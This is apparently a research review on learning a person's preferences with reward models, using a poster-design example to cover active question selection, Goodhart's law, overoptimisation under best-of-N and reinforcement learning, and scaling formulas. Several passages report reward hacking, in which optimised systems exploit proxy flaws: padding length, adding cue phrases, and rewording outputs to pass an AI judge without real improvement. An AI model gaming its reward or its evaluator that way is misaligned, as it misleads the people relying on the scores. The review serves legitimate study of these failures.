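| Samples of the network's last layer | +0.03 | Yes |
| Kalman filter over 200 numbers, the paper's new method | +0.01 | No |
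| Networks with randomly disabled parts (dropout) | −0.02 | No |

How uncertainty was represented often mattered more than how the questions were chosen. With interactively chosen questions, the Kalman filter scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble and 0.25 higher than dropout. Choosing the questions raised the Kalman filter's score by only 0.01, so it must have scored higher with random questions than the ensemble did with chosen ones.

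The gain also depended on the acquisition rule. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, choosing questions interactively no longer improved the Kalman filter's results overall. With disagreement, the filter did far worse on two tasks, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a large maze. Robots trained with the learned reward models all performed about equally well, even though some of the models had predicted answers much better than others.

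The results for chatbots are also mixed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many rules waste questions by looking only at how precise an estimate is. Suppose the model estimates that poster A is 3 points better than B, give or take 2. This is imprecise, but A almost certainly wins. If C is 0.5 points better than D, give or take 1, the estimate is more precise but the winner is still in doubt. Their rule therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of

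margin of error − |estimated gap|

This is −1 for A and B, and 0.5 for C and D, so the program asks about C and D.

The new rule can provably save many questions. Suppose there are ten unrelated pairs, nine with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions the program needs is proportional to 10/0.1², or 1,000, if it spreads them evenly, and to 10 + 1/0.1², or 110, if it uses the new rule. However, most of the questions under the new rule go to the pair with a gap of 0.1, where a mistake would lose the designer only a tenth of a point. The rule is designed to get every pair in the right order, which is more than she needs.

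Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. The program selected 50 pairs at a time, looked up the recorded choices, and refitted a linear reward model. Models trained on the rule's selections predicted held-out choices better than models trained on pairs selected at random or by four other rules. Zhao and Jun then used the models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The new rule did better than all five alternatives, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

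One of those alternatives asked about the pair with the smallest estimated gap. It started slowly on the chatbot data but eventually almost caught up. But in a simulation with 100 pairs, it did much worse than every other method, including random selection. Forty of the pairs had small gaps and differed in nearly the same way, so the program kept asking about them and learned little about the rest. The simulation used more than 10,000 answers, which the designer would never give, but the same problem could occur on a smaller scale if the program asked ten questions about near-identical blue posters and learned very little about red ones.

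Other researchers have looked for pairs with large gaps in quality instead. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, then chose two of the answers for an AI judge to compare. One of their rules draws a plausible score for every answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. Chatbots and reward models trained on the resulting data did as well as or better than those trained on data from fixed selection methods, with as little as a sixth of the comparisons. Their rules also beat one that picks the most uncertain pair.

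By contrast, Oh, Lee and colleagues (*Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing the questions. They trained chatbots directly on comparisons between the chatbot's own answers, without a separate reward model. Their program chose the prompts on which the chatbot's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gap. The resulting chatbots won about as many comparisons as those trained on random pairs, but each round of training took about 20 times as long.

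Choosing the pairs did help in one respect, by preserving the general abilities of the small model Gemma-2B. With random pairs, its average accuracy on standard tests fell sharply in some training runs, by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. It hardly changed when the program chose the pairs. The difference between random and chosen pairs was much smaller for stronger models.

The two studies may disagree because their programs had different answers to choose from. Thirty models of different sizes produce both very good and very bad answers, so a random pair can easily be a poor choice for comparison. A single chatbot's answers vary less, and Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are already informative enough. They also tested only one rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. AI judges made the comparisons in both studies, so neither tested whether people would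 find the chosen pairs easy to judge.

For the designer's ten questions, these results favour information gain over disagreement, but it may not be much better than choosing questions at random. If the pile contains many near-duplicates, a simple rule against asking about similar posters twice may provide much of the benefit.

### A wrong model asks the wrong questions

The program chooses questions using its current probability estimates, so an error in those estimates can affect what it asks next. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the designer caring about pictures, when she actually cares about lettering. The question with 90% reliability would be the best way to correct this, but its information gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0.12 because the program's estimate is already close to certain. Even if the program asks that question, it needs two correct answers before it rates lettering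 as more likely than pictures.

Merker and colleagues studied a similar problem with robots. A person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee and concentrates on keeping the mug away from a laptop, giving little thought to how close the robot passes to people. The program may infer from these demonstrations that she doesn't mind the robot passing close to people, and then has to use its early questions to correct the mistake.

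Their solution is to change the prior before asking any questions. The program keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated carefully, discards what it learned about features the person neglected, and assumes irrelevant features have little weight. The program is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically targets them.

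In simulations, the models were compared by the true utility of the 20 movements each ranked highest. Across 20 settings, the new prior raised this utility by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a setting with two neglected features. Both programs chose their questions by information gain, so these figures show the benefit of the new prior, not of choosing questions over asking them at random.

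Twelve people then tried the system, and the new prior again led to significantly better results. But the researchers told participants what to want, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. They also gave the program the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to work out from the demonstrations. In the simulations, mistakes in this list put the program at a disadvantage until it had collected enough answers to compensate.

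A prior can't make up for a feature the model lacks, such as whether the date on a poster is right. A question about two posters that differ only in the date has an information gain of zero, so the program has no basis for choosing the question that would reveal the missing feature.

A few random questions are therefore worth keeping. They also test the model more fairly, since the chosen questions are an unusual sample. Statistical formulas can fail for the same reason. Besides their simple rule, Zhao and Jun present an algorithm with an accuracy guarantee. It has to ask all the chosen questions from its main rounds again at the end, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the selection of questions doesn't depend on the answers used to fit the model.

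Interactive methods can also go wrong when several people answer. Suppose one designer cares about pictures and another about lettering, but the program assumes they share one utility function. After one answer from each, the probabilities are back at 50–50, and the program again estimates that the same question would yield 0.53 bits. It could keep asking that question forever, because it treats a real difference between two people as uncertainty.

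This may explain another result from Zhou and Biyik. When they replaced the simulated answers with comparisons from many human annotators, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and none gained from choosing its questions. They suspect that the annotators had different preferences. Another possible cause is that each annotator's answers were less consistent than the simulated ones, in which case the same problem would arise with a single designer.

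### Interviews by language models

In all these methods, the designer judges posters and the program interprets her answers using features it already has. A language model can instead ask her in words what she wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced this approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The language model asks open-ended questions or invents borderline cases for the person to label, then uses the conversation to predict the person's decisions in new cases. The paper reports that GATE can overcome many of the problems with asking people to write their own instructions or label examples.

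An interview can reveal preferences that scores don't. If the language model asks the designer what would rule a poster out, she might say a wrong date or text across the singer's face. The 40 posters she graded might not include either fault. Even if one had text across the singer's face and she gave it a 3, the grade wouldn't show whether she disliked the text or the colours. She can also state a condition, such as liking dense text only on posters for festivals with many acts. A linear model would need a special feature to represent this condition and many grades to learn it.

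But her answers still need interpreting. "Bold" could mean bright colours or thick letters. She may also sincerely say that legibility matters most, but keep choosing posters for their impact. The program has to show her some posters to find out what she means and what she actually prefers.

The interview can also influence her. "Should the poster feel energetic?" invites a yes, and a long discussion of colour suggests that colour is important. People also often answer questions about which they have no real preference, a problem related to Ghafouri and colleagues' work on non-attitudes. If a language model treats such an answer as fact and bases its next questions on it, it could produce a detailed description of a taste the designer doesn't have.

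The robot study by Merker and colleagues tested a mild form of such guidance. In some conditions, the program showed people which feature it was uncertain about, with a request to focus on that feature when comparing movements. This improved the learned reward, made the questions easier to answer, and reduced workload. But people didn't significantly prefer the guided versions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

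If people consider only the named feature, the program learns what they want from that feature, but not how much it matters compared with the others. In simulations where only one feature was unclear, the quality of the selected movements peaked after a few questions and then declined. The user study couldn't show whether the guidance changed what people wanted, because the researchers assigned the objectives.

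An interviewer can reduce the risk by asking "Does colour matter to you here?" before asking which colours the designer likes, and by accepting "no" as an answer. It can then show her pairs of posters that differ in the qualities she mentioned. Her 40 grades provide another check, because she gave them before any interviewer could influence her. If she says in the interview that she loves dense text but gave low grades to most of the text-heavy posters, the interviewer should ask again before acting on her answer.

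## Why does search drive the model's scores away from the person's preferences?

After ten more questions, the program has fitted the best reward model it can. It scores all 5,000 posters and shows the designer the top one, which has a proxy score of 9.6. She gives it an 8. She then runs an evolutionary search overnight to generate new posters. By morning, the top poster has a proxy score of 13, but she gives it a 4.

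In the first case, the search helped her, but by less than the proxy score predicted. In the second, the search made things worse while the proxy score kept rising, which is called overoptimisation. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." At least three mechanisms can produce the effect the law describes, and a real search can involve all of them.

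### Selection favours lucky errors

Suppose the posters' true utilities are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors are also normal, independent of utility, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.75. The errors average about zero across all the posters, but not among those with the highest proxy scores. A poster can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the highest-scoring poster is usually both good and overrated.

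Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case:

expected true utility = mean + (proxy score − mean) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of true utility and E is the variance of the error. Here V is 1 and E is 0.5625, so the fraction V/(V + E) is 0.64, and each extra point of proxy score adds only 0.64 points of true utility.

| Posters searched | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true utility | Best true utility available |
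|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.7 |

This effect is often called the winner's curse. The program could correct for it by moving every proxy score 36% of the way back toward the mean, but the order would stay the same, so the same poster would win. The correction changes the winner only if the model is less certain about some posters than others, which is the idea behind cautious selection.

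In this example, searching more posters always gives a better result on average. Lucky errors like these can explain why the designer gave the first winner an 8 instead of a 9.6, but not why she gave the second a 4.

### Search reaches unfamiliar candidates

Take the earlier example of a linear model fitted to posters that are 10% to 30% text, and suppose the designer's true utility peaks at 30% and then falls. Even if her grades contain no error at all, the model's straight line goes badly wrong outside the range she graded:

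| Share of poster covered by text | True utility | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 40% | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 9.7 |

Within the graded range, the model is off by at most about 0.3 points, so it would look excellent when tested on similar posters. Beyond 30%, its score keeps rising while true utility falls.

Here the search follows the model's slope past the point where her preferences reverse, so the model's errors in that direction are always too high. The random errors in the earlier formula for a linear model were as likely to be too low as too high.

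How soon this happens depends on the search method. If one poster in 1,000 is half text, a best-of-8 search will rarely find one, but a batch of 5,000 will contain about five. Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can go further by making such posters common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in chatbots. Strong optimisation pushes the generator toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the scores for those outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

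Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score answers higher the longer they are, without limit. The researchers have seen trained chatbots write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

### Search can raise a stand-in for quality

A model can also score ordinary-looking candidates incorrectly. Suppose many of the best posters in the pile have a paper texture, because the image generator adds one when prompted for professional work. The designer doesn't care about texture, but the model learns to give it 2 points.

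This does little harm while the program is choosing from the pile, where textured posters are better on average. But an evolutionary search can add texture to any poster, including a bad one, which raises the proxy score by 2 points but leaves the designer's utility the same. The model learned a correlation that held in the pile, and the search breaks it by changing texture without changing quality.

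Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found a similar weakness in reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. They added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller of two reward models scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one did so about 25% of the time. Summaries of posts that do ask for advice often contain such a question, so the smaller model had probably learned to associate it with quality. A generator trained on that model could have raised its score by adding the question to every summary.

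The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it longer, the larger model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

Search can make answers much longer. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback, picking the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the added length may have been a real improvement, because the human annotators also preferred longer answers. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the share of people who preferred their best model's summaries to human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

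Penalising length may not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse, possibly because length was only one of several stand-ins for what people prefer and optimisation shifted to the others.

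### An example with three posters

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a generator can make only three posters:

| Poster | Chance of being generated | True utility | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

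The proxy score is 60% true utility and 40% irrelevant feature. It does well on an ordinary test, where it correctly orders two different posters drawn at random 92% of the time and has a correlation of 0.88 with true utility. But poster C, the worst of the three, has the highest proxy score.

Gans uses these numbers to study reinforcement learning, but we can also apply them to best-of-N. The search returns C if at least one of the N draws is C. It returns B only if every draw is B, and otherwise it returns A. The probabilities are therefore

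P(C) = 1 − 0.98ᴺ

P(B) = 0.49ᴺ

P(A) = 0.98ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ

With four draws, these are 0.0776, 0.0576 and 0.8647. The expected true utility is

0.9 × 0.8647 + 0.6 × 0.0576 + 0.4 × 0.0776 = 0.844

Repeating the calculation for other values of N gives:

| N | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Expected proxy score | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
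| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first the search helps, because it mostly chooses between A and B, which the model ranks correctly. True utility peaks at N = 4. After that there is little left to gain from avoiding B, and each extra draw is another chance to find C. By N = 19 the designer would be slightly better off with a random poster. Between N = 4 and N = 100, the proxy score rises by only 0.024 while true utility falls by 0.378.

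Reinforcement learning leads to the same result. Gans shows that as the penalty for moving away from the original generator shrinks to zero, the generator produces C almost every time, and expected true utility approaches 0.4.

If C's proxy score were 0.61 instead of 0.64, A would rank first and more search would always help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, even if its scores are wrong. The paper also proves that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps between scores affect training.

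### Large errors matter more than typical ones

In the three-poster example, the model overestimates the worst poster the most. If errors are instead independent of quality, search may still help, depending on how often the model makes very large errors.

If a poster's proxy score is 10 points above average, the poster may be exceptionally good, the model may have made a large error, or both. If the model's errors are normally distributed, a 10-point error is so rare that a good poster with a moderate error is the more likely explanation. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. Huge errors are then uncommon but not extremely rare, and a single large error is the most likely explanation.

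To see the difference, suppose true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of about 1.7. In one case the errors are normal. In the other they follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. The table gives a poster's expected true utility, relative to the average poster:

| Proxy score above average | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
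|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The heavy-tailed model is more reliable at low scores, because most of its errors are smaller, but it is almost useless at high scores. With normal errors, the top-scoring poster out of 5,000 would typically score about 7 and be 1.8 points better than average. With heavy-tailed errors, it would score around 20 and be only 0.2 points better than average.

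*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the score's errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the candidates' average true utility falls back to that of an ordinary candidate. If the errors have light enough tails and utility has no upper limit, their average true utility grows without limit.

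A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the proxy overrates one output in a million by 1,000 points. If a generator produced that output 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally, its average proxy score would rise by about 10 points. The KL divergence would be only about 0.08, less than half the bound for best-of-2, so the penalty would barely increase, and 99% of the outputs would be no better than before.

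Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot were close to normally distributed. On random strings of text, a second, smaller reward model's scores also looked normal, but the first model's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for text with extreme scores. If a generator produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. So catastrophic Goodhart seems unlikely for these two models, although future reward models could have heavier tails.

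The theorem that search keeps raising true utility when errors are light-tailed requires the errors to be independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to be false in practice. If errors are independent, even heavy-tailed ones can only bring the designer back to an average poster. The designer does worse than that only if the search favours posters that are both overrated and worse than average, like C or the poster that is half text.

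### Experiments with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation takes a lot of human judgements, because researchers have to detect small changes in quality at many levels of search pressure. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these judgements by using a gold reward model in place of people.

They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They used the smaller models to guide best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. In this setup the gold score is the true utility by definition, so they could measure it as often as they liked.

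The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the curves well, with *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and *R* as the improvement in gold score:

best-of-N: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α describes how much the search helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-N, the curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, which is reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 candidates. The improvement would disappear at *d* = 5, but reaching that distance would take about 200 billion candidates. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

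The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates and tested it on searches of up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. With larger reward models, β decreased smoothly, so the benefits of search lasted longer. More comparisons also helped, but how much search a given amount of feedback supports is a separate question.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, and also to overoptimise. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare search pressure between methods. Penalising KL divergence during training did no better than stopping earlier, but they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

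Gao and colleagues suggest that α mostly reflects lucky errors and β mostly reflects unfamiliar outputs. They argue that independent normal errors can slow the improvement but never reverse it, so something else must cause the fall. This argument is reasonable, but they did not measure the two mechanisms separately.

The larger limitation is the gold model. If it scored long answers higher regardless of content, the experiment would count length as true quality and would not detect any resulting harm. The gold model's scores were also consistent, while people often contradict themselves. Since all the models came from the same GPT-3 family, the smaller ones may have shared some of the gold model's errors. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out the difference between the labels people give and what they want.

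### The location of the errors

Most later experiments kept this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived a formula that includes the amount of preference data. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its picks higher proxy scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored its picks lowest.

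*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable, on theoretical grounds, for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N. This holds only under certain conditions, because a proxy can also be harmless or be harmful from the start.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with an example of five outputs. The most common output is worthless, and the unaided generator has an average true utility of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-N raises true utility to 0.68 at N = 8, then lowers it to 0.10 as N grows into the thousands. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, true utility falls to 0.18 at N = 2 and never recovers.

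So a search can do damage without going far. Wahi proves that if the model's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average error of the outputs can grow by at most

M × √(KL / 2)

But the average error can never grow by more than M, so the formula is no longer useful once the KL divergence reaches 2. For best-of-N, this happens at about N = 20 by the usual formula for KL divergence. Below that, the formula gives only an upper limit on the damage, because a search that moves a short distance toward an error can do more harm than one that moves a long distance away from it.

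Wahi compares three ways of optimising a language model: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting the prompt that it uses for every task. Selection can only return what the model already produces, so it may need many samples to find a rare error, whereas changing the weights can make a rare error common. Adding one sentence to the prompt can change every output, even though rewriting a prompt seems like a smaller intervention and people can read the new prompt.

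In one commercial system, an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt so that the model's explanations used vocabulary more likely to pass an AI judge's test. The share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change. This was a single case without a controlled comparison. In the five-output example, a simple stand-in for prompt changes did the least damage with one proxy but still a lot with the other, so Wahi doesn't rank any of the three as safest in general.

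### When people judge the results

Almost all of this evidence uses a model as the judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says nearly all earlier work did this because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Its own "realistic" test used GPT-4o to imitate people. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies retraining on new answers, used a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge. Few experiments have had people judge outputs at several levels of search pressure, and the two clearest examples with language models are from 2020 and 2023.

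In a 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several summarisers on the same reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how strongly each was optimised. People compared the resulting summaries with ones written by humans. They liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after stronger optimisation, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. With enough optimisation, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

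The researchers also had people judge best-of-N searches with N up to 2,048. Summary quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when the search used ROUGE, a standard measure that counts how many words a summary shares with a reference, than when it used their reward models. When best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score, people found the summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the original generator. These human judgments give some support to Gao and colleagues' similar finding with a gold model.

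*AlpacaFarm* found the same pattern in chatbots that followed general instructions. The researchers trained reward models on human comparisons, applied increasing amounts of search, and had people compare the results with answers from an older OpenAI model. The win rate rose and then declined. At their best settings, reinforcement learning raised it from 44% to 55%, and best-of-N raised it to about 51%.

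The researchers then repeated the experiment with AI annotators. A single GPT-4 annotator agreed with the human majority slightly more often than individual people did, and training on its answers produced no overoptimisation. The decline appeared when they used 13 different AI annotators and deliberately made some of the answers wrong. It also seemed to appear when they made some answers wrong without varying the annotators. The researchers suggest that inconsistent human answers lead to worse reward models, which fail sooner.

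Inconsistent labels can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation with perfectly consistent ones. Still, experiments with a consistent judge may make search look safer than it is with people. In *AlpacaFarm*, the AI data suggested that best-of-1,024 was much better than reinforcement learning, but the human data contradicted this.

There are few human-judged curves partly because of their cost, but imprecision is a bigger problem. *AlpacaFarm* paid $242 for people to evaluate one chatbot on 805 instructions, so a curve with ten points would have cost about $2,400. Each win rate had a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so a fall of 3 points between two settings could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error would take four times as many judgements.

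Both experiments also pooled the answers of many people. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to match the researchers' standards, and *AlpacaFarm* kept only the annotators who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. The designer therefore can't use either result to determine how far she can search with a model of her own taste before its picks get worse, especially if the model is fitted to 40 grades. She could get a rough estimate by having the program pick several posters from random samples of each size (10, 100 and 1,000), then grading the picks in a random order without seeing their proxy scores.

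## How much search can a given amount of feedback support?

The designer could find roughly where to stop searching by grading the program's picks from samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 posters, but this takes more of her time. It would be easier to calculate how far to search from the number of answers she has already given. Aouad and colleagues derived a formula that links the two.

### The formula

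In their model, each candidate's true utility is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Someone chooses M pairs of candidates before seeing any answers, and a person compares them. The program then picks a candidate for a new prompt, and each candidate has a probability *p* of being relevant to that prompt. If the search pressure, measured by KL divergence, is at most K, the chosen candidate's average gain over a random one is at most

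σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)})

Only the smaller of the two terms counts, so a program gains nothing from more search when it has too few answers, or from more answers when it hardly searches.

The limit from K would apply even if the program had the exact value of every utility. For example, a program that delivers only the best 5% of posters makes each of them 20 times as likely, which takes a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3. If utilities are normally distributed, those posters average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, which is below the formula's limit of √6, or about 2.4. Aouad and colleagues prove the limit in general by showing that the gain is at most K/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*. This bound is smallest when *t* = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

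M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M candidates. The utilities are independent, so the answers contain no information about any other candidate, and picking one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the program finds the best of the compared candidates that are relevant to the prompt, and there are on average at most 2*p*M of these. The best of *n* draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log *n*) above the mean, which gives the second term. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of picking an average candidate instead.

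The designer has only one brief, so every poster is relevant and *p* is 1. With 100 comparisons, the gain is at most √(2 log 201), or about 3.3 standard deviations of utility, and with 10,000 it is at most about 4.5. If the comparisons came from many different briefs and only 1% of the posters were relevant to this one, the limit with 100 comparisons would fall to 1.5.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow at the same rate as log(*p*M). If K grows more slowly, some of the benefit of the answers is lost, and if it grows faster, the search risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so this means increasing N in proportion to M. A designer who doubles her comparisons can search twice as many posters. The advice doesn't give her a starting number, though. The two terms are equal at about 550 posters for 100 comparisons, but the theory doesn't establish that a real reward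 model is safe up to that point.

### A ceiling, not a forecast

A comparison gives the program much less information than the exact utilities of both posters, which the counting argument assumes it learns. Suppose the designer compares 100 separate pairs and never makes a mistake. The program then knows 100 winners but can't tell which winner is best, and the winner of a random pair is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing another 10,000 separate pairs wouldn't raise that average.

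She would do better to compare 14 posters with each other, which takes 91 comparisons and identifies the best one, for an average gain of 1.7. Aouad and colleagues use this design to prove that some programs come reasonably close to the limit. When both the search and the number of comparisons are very large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The gap is wider at sizes a person can manage. For example, 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 posters this way, and the best averages 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a limit of 4.5.

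Choosing the pairs in advance also wastes answers. With a knockout tournament, in which winners are compared with other winners, the designer could find the best of 101 posters in 100 comparisons, for a gain of 2.5. The model excludes tournaments because their later pairs depend on earlier answers.

The ceiling assumes that the posters' utilities are independent, but reward models rely on them being related. Suppose the designer cares only about the size of the picture, and the program knows this but not whether she prefers large pictures or small ones. After one reliable comparison, the program knows which she prefers and can find the best of all 5,000 posters. That poster is about 3.7 standard deviations above average, whereas the formula would limit the gain from one comparison to 1.5. The ceiling therefore applies to a program that can't generalise from one poster to another, and the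 designer shouldn't treat it as a limit on hers.

### The formula in an experiment

Aouad and colleagues then tested whether gains grow this slowly with real reward models. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each trained model then chose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

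They fitted four simple curves to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve explains, for three of the settings:

| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, clean labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

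With clean labels, √log M also fitted the larger models' results well: R² was 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. In the noisy setting, random errors based on the Bradley–Terry model reversed 33.6% of the labels. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a method that imitates reinforcement learning.

The experiment is good evidence that the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root in √log M. Each curve has two parameters fitted to only ten points, and √log M and log M have nearly the same shape over this range. For the smallest model with noisy labels, log M fits slightly better.

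The results also can't confirm the reasoning behind the formula. The 128 prompts were new, so no answer to them had appeared in any comparison, and the theory taken literally would predict no gain. The reward models did well because they generalised, which the theory represents only through the number *p*. The fits also don't test the advice about K, because they describe how high the peak is, not which N produces it. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores.

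No person judged any of the answers. The pairs were fixed in advance, and the smallest training set had 600 comparisons, many more than the designer's 50 answers. The theory assumes normally distributed utilities, but the gold scores for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were skewed toward low values. They leave two topics for future work: human preferences and questions that depend on earlier answers.

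### When to stop

Without a reliable formula, the designer can estimate a stopping point from a fresh set of grades. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, a method for doing this. It can estimate the result for every N from one batch of candidates that have both proxy and true scores.

The method replaces each proxy score with its rank *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If *Q*(*u*) is the average true utility of candidates at rank *u*, the expected true utility of best-of-N is

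∫ *Q*(*u*) × N*u*ᴺ⁻¹ d*u*

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor N*u*ᴺ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's rank. As N grows, it concentrates near 1. HedgeTune looks for the N at which the integral stops rising.

Suppose the designer grades ten posters from each of four bands of the program's ranking. Those ranked 1 to 10 average 5, those ranked 11 to 100 average 8, those ranked 101 to 1,000 average 7, and the rest average 5. For each N, we can work out how often the winner comes from each band and average the grades accordingly:

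| N | Winner ranks in the top 10 | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 2% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 18% | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 5.4 |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 5.0 |

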